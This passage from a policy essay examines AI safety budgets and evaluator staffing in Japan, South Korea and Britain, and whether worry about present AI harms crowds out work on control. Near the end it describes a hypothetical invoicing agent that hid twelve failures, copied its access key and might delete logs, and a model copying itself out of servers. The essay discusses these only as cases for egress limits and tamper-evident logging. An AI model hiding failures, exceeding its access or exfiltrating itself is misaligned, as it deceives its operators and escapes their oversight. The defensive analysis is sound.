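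The follow-on programme does have a shared budget. In January 2026 the economy ministry drew up a plan that both strengthens the Japan AI Safety Institute and pays for research on robots that work beside people and AI that helps in daily life. The plan requires researchers to test their methods on four products and publish a guideline with standards for AI agents by March 2027, but it gives no sum for either the institute or the research. If the ministry published both sums each year, outsiders could see whether robot research was gaining at the institute's expense.

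### South Korea's 224-fold gap

In *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, 박 (2026) reports figures that a lawmaker, Lee Ju-hee, obtained from South Korea's science ministry. For 2027, the ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much as on AI safety and trust. That puts the safety budget between 27 and 30 billion won, or about 0.3% of the ministry's AI spending.

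South Korea's proposed AI budget grew by 84.3% in a year, according to 서 (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The largest item is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. The total was still 9.4 trillion won after a National Assembly session on 2 December. That day, 김 (2026) wrote in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that industry and academics wanted the government to buy more Korean AI as well.

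The budget is growing so fast that safety could get more money and its share of the budget could still fall. To show crowding out, one would need the 2026 figure for safety and some sign that officials had considered a larger one for 2027.

The budget headings also make it hard to compare spending on different safety concerns. Models for security work and technology to detect AI hacking come under the 5.6 trillion won for top-level models and technology, which also covers chips. Technology against deepfake crime is funded outside the AI budget, so the ministry could double that spending without changing the AI budget. The money comes from a separate 854 billion won for regional development and social problems, which also pays for research on disasters and illegal drugs.

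### When six people have to choose

Crowding out is more likely to affect staff time than money. A government can approve a supplementary budget faster than it can train an evaluator, and J-AISI reports a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad.

Suppose each of South Korea's six evaluators works 44 weeks a year, for a total of 264 person-weeks, and a thorough test of one model for one danger takes four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. The team can then do 11 such tests a year. If the government wants hacking tests on four new models, seven tests remain for everything else. If a model like Claude Mythos causes alarm and the government asks for eight hacking tests instead, only three remain. Tests of whether agents resist control might then disappear from the schedule, even though the budget is the same and nobody decided against them.

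Apart from the headcount, these numbers are invented. Evidence of crowding out would be a work plan that includes a control test, followed by a later version that postpones the test for lack of staff. An institute could publish both versions without revealing a model's weaknesses. At UK AISI, which has a Control team and about 200 people, a sudden request for hacking tests would disrupt control work less.

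The hacking tests might also be the right choice, because six people should probably start with a danger that they can measure and that criminals can exploit now.

### Does one worry displace another?

Attention is easier to study than budgets. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used experiments to test whether stories about AI escaping human control make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

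The two political scientists recruited 10,800 people online in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some saw no headlines. The others each read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines and introductions would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

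People who read headlines about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause one. The table compares their ratings of immediate harms with those of people who saw no headlines. The P-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce a difference of that size, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing dozens of hypotheses.

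| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

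Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts, though only one of the six is statistically convincing. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in June. The title's "do not distract" is slightly stronger than this evidence supports, but large-scale distraction looks unlikely.

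Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, regardless of the headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found a compatible result. Public concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while campaigns built on extinction have not mobilised people for long. Some of these researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to get this right.

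The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as confirmation that concerns about AI generally reinforce each other. That may well be true of public opinion, but it doesn't follow for institutions. A survey participant can give bias and extinction eight points each, because one rating doesn't limit the other. A director with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in fairness and a specialist in deception. The surveys did include some questions that asked people to rank concerns, which is closer to the director's problem, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

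*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi's regressions also test only whether fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. They don't test the complaint about security and authenticity, which is that concern about present harms crowds out concern about control.

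### The charge that extreme risks take up the room

Many critics make the opposite accusation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The article adds a complaint from poorer countries, arguing that wealthy societies worry about future suffering while ignoring what people elsewhere already suffer. It points to Kenya, which had misinformation wars even before large language models.

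*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment, which draws attention away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. More investment also need not mean less attention to bias, because companies worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

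The British record gives this charge some support. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project only five months after the technology secretary excluded bias from its work in a letter. Of all the changes at national institutes, this comes closest to replacing one concern, bias, with another, alignment.

This is still not a documented transfer, because the letter lists no staff or money that moved from bias to other work, and there may have been little to move. The minister justified the change on grounds of security, not the danger of losing control. Another possible explanation is political, since the letter grouped bias with freedom of speech, a sensitive subject with the new American administration.

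Spending on labour harms is even harder to trace. J-AISI's evaluation guide warns that agents may take people's jobs, but an AI institute is unlikely to fund work on that problem. A labour ministry may be paying for retraining from a budget that AI officials don't see. Someone who read only the institutes' accounts would conclude that governments were ignoring the subject.

### Where security and provenance work also helps control

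Money spent on security also helps with control when the same work serves both purposes. For example, a company that wants to stop thieves from stealing its model might limit the data leaving its servers to 10 gigabytes a day. A one-terabyte model would then take 100 days to get out, which gives staff time to notice. The limit works just as well if the model is trying to copy itself.

Access rights are another example. On 30 October 2026 Japan's communications ministry began work on the next update of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, due in March 2027. The draft approach would set separate measures for developers, providers and users of AI agents and robots, including minimal permissions and a way to stop the system when something goes wrong, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). A security specialist would recommend much the same measures against a hijacked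 agent.

Provenance methods can help too, if engineers apply them to an agent's actions instead of to photographs. Take the agent that issued invoices overnight, hid twelve failures and copied its access key. Logging software outside the agent's reach could record each action *aᵢ* and calculate a hash from it and the previous hash:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)*

The company keeps the latest hash on another machine. If the agent later deletes the record of the copied key, every hash after that point changes. The chain then no longer ends in the value the company stored, so the company can detect the deletion.

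The chain protects the record of what the agent did, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's own report is true. If the agent signed a claim that all forty invoices went out, a valid signature would prove only which agent made the claim. Somebody would still have to compare the claim with the log. The provenance records that the Coalition for Secure AI wants for models have a similar limit, since a model that learned a bad goal in training can still have an accurate record.

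The medical part of the NEDO project suggests that human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. AIST and the University of the Ryukyus confirmed that people who make the final decision may misjudge how accurate an AI system is, and that this affects how they use it. A supervisor who trusts an agent too much will approve a harmful action as readily as a harmless one. Better authentication would not solve this problem, because it only confirms that the request came from the agent.

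Companies also lose more by restricting agents as the agents become more useful. A company can keep an agent away from its payment system until it wants the agent to make payments. After that, the company cannot use permission lists and signed logs to predict how the agent will use its access. Predicting that takes research on how models acquire their goals and whether they keep them under pressure. Of the funds in the table of staff and money, only the Alignment Project exists to fund that research.
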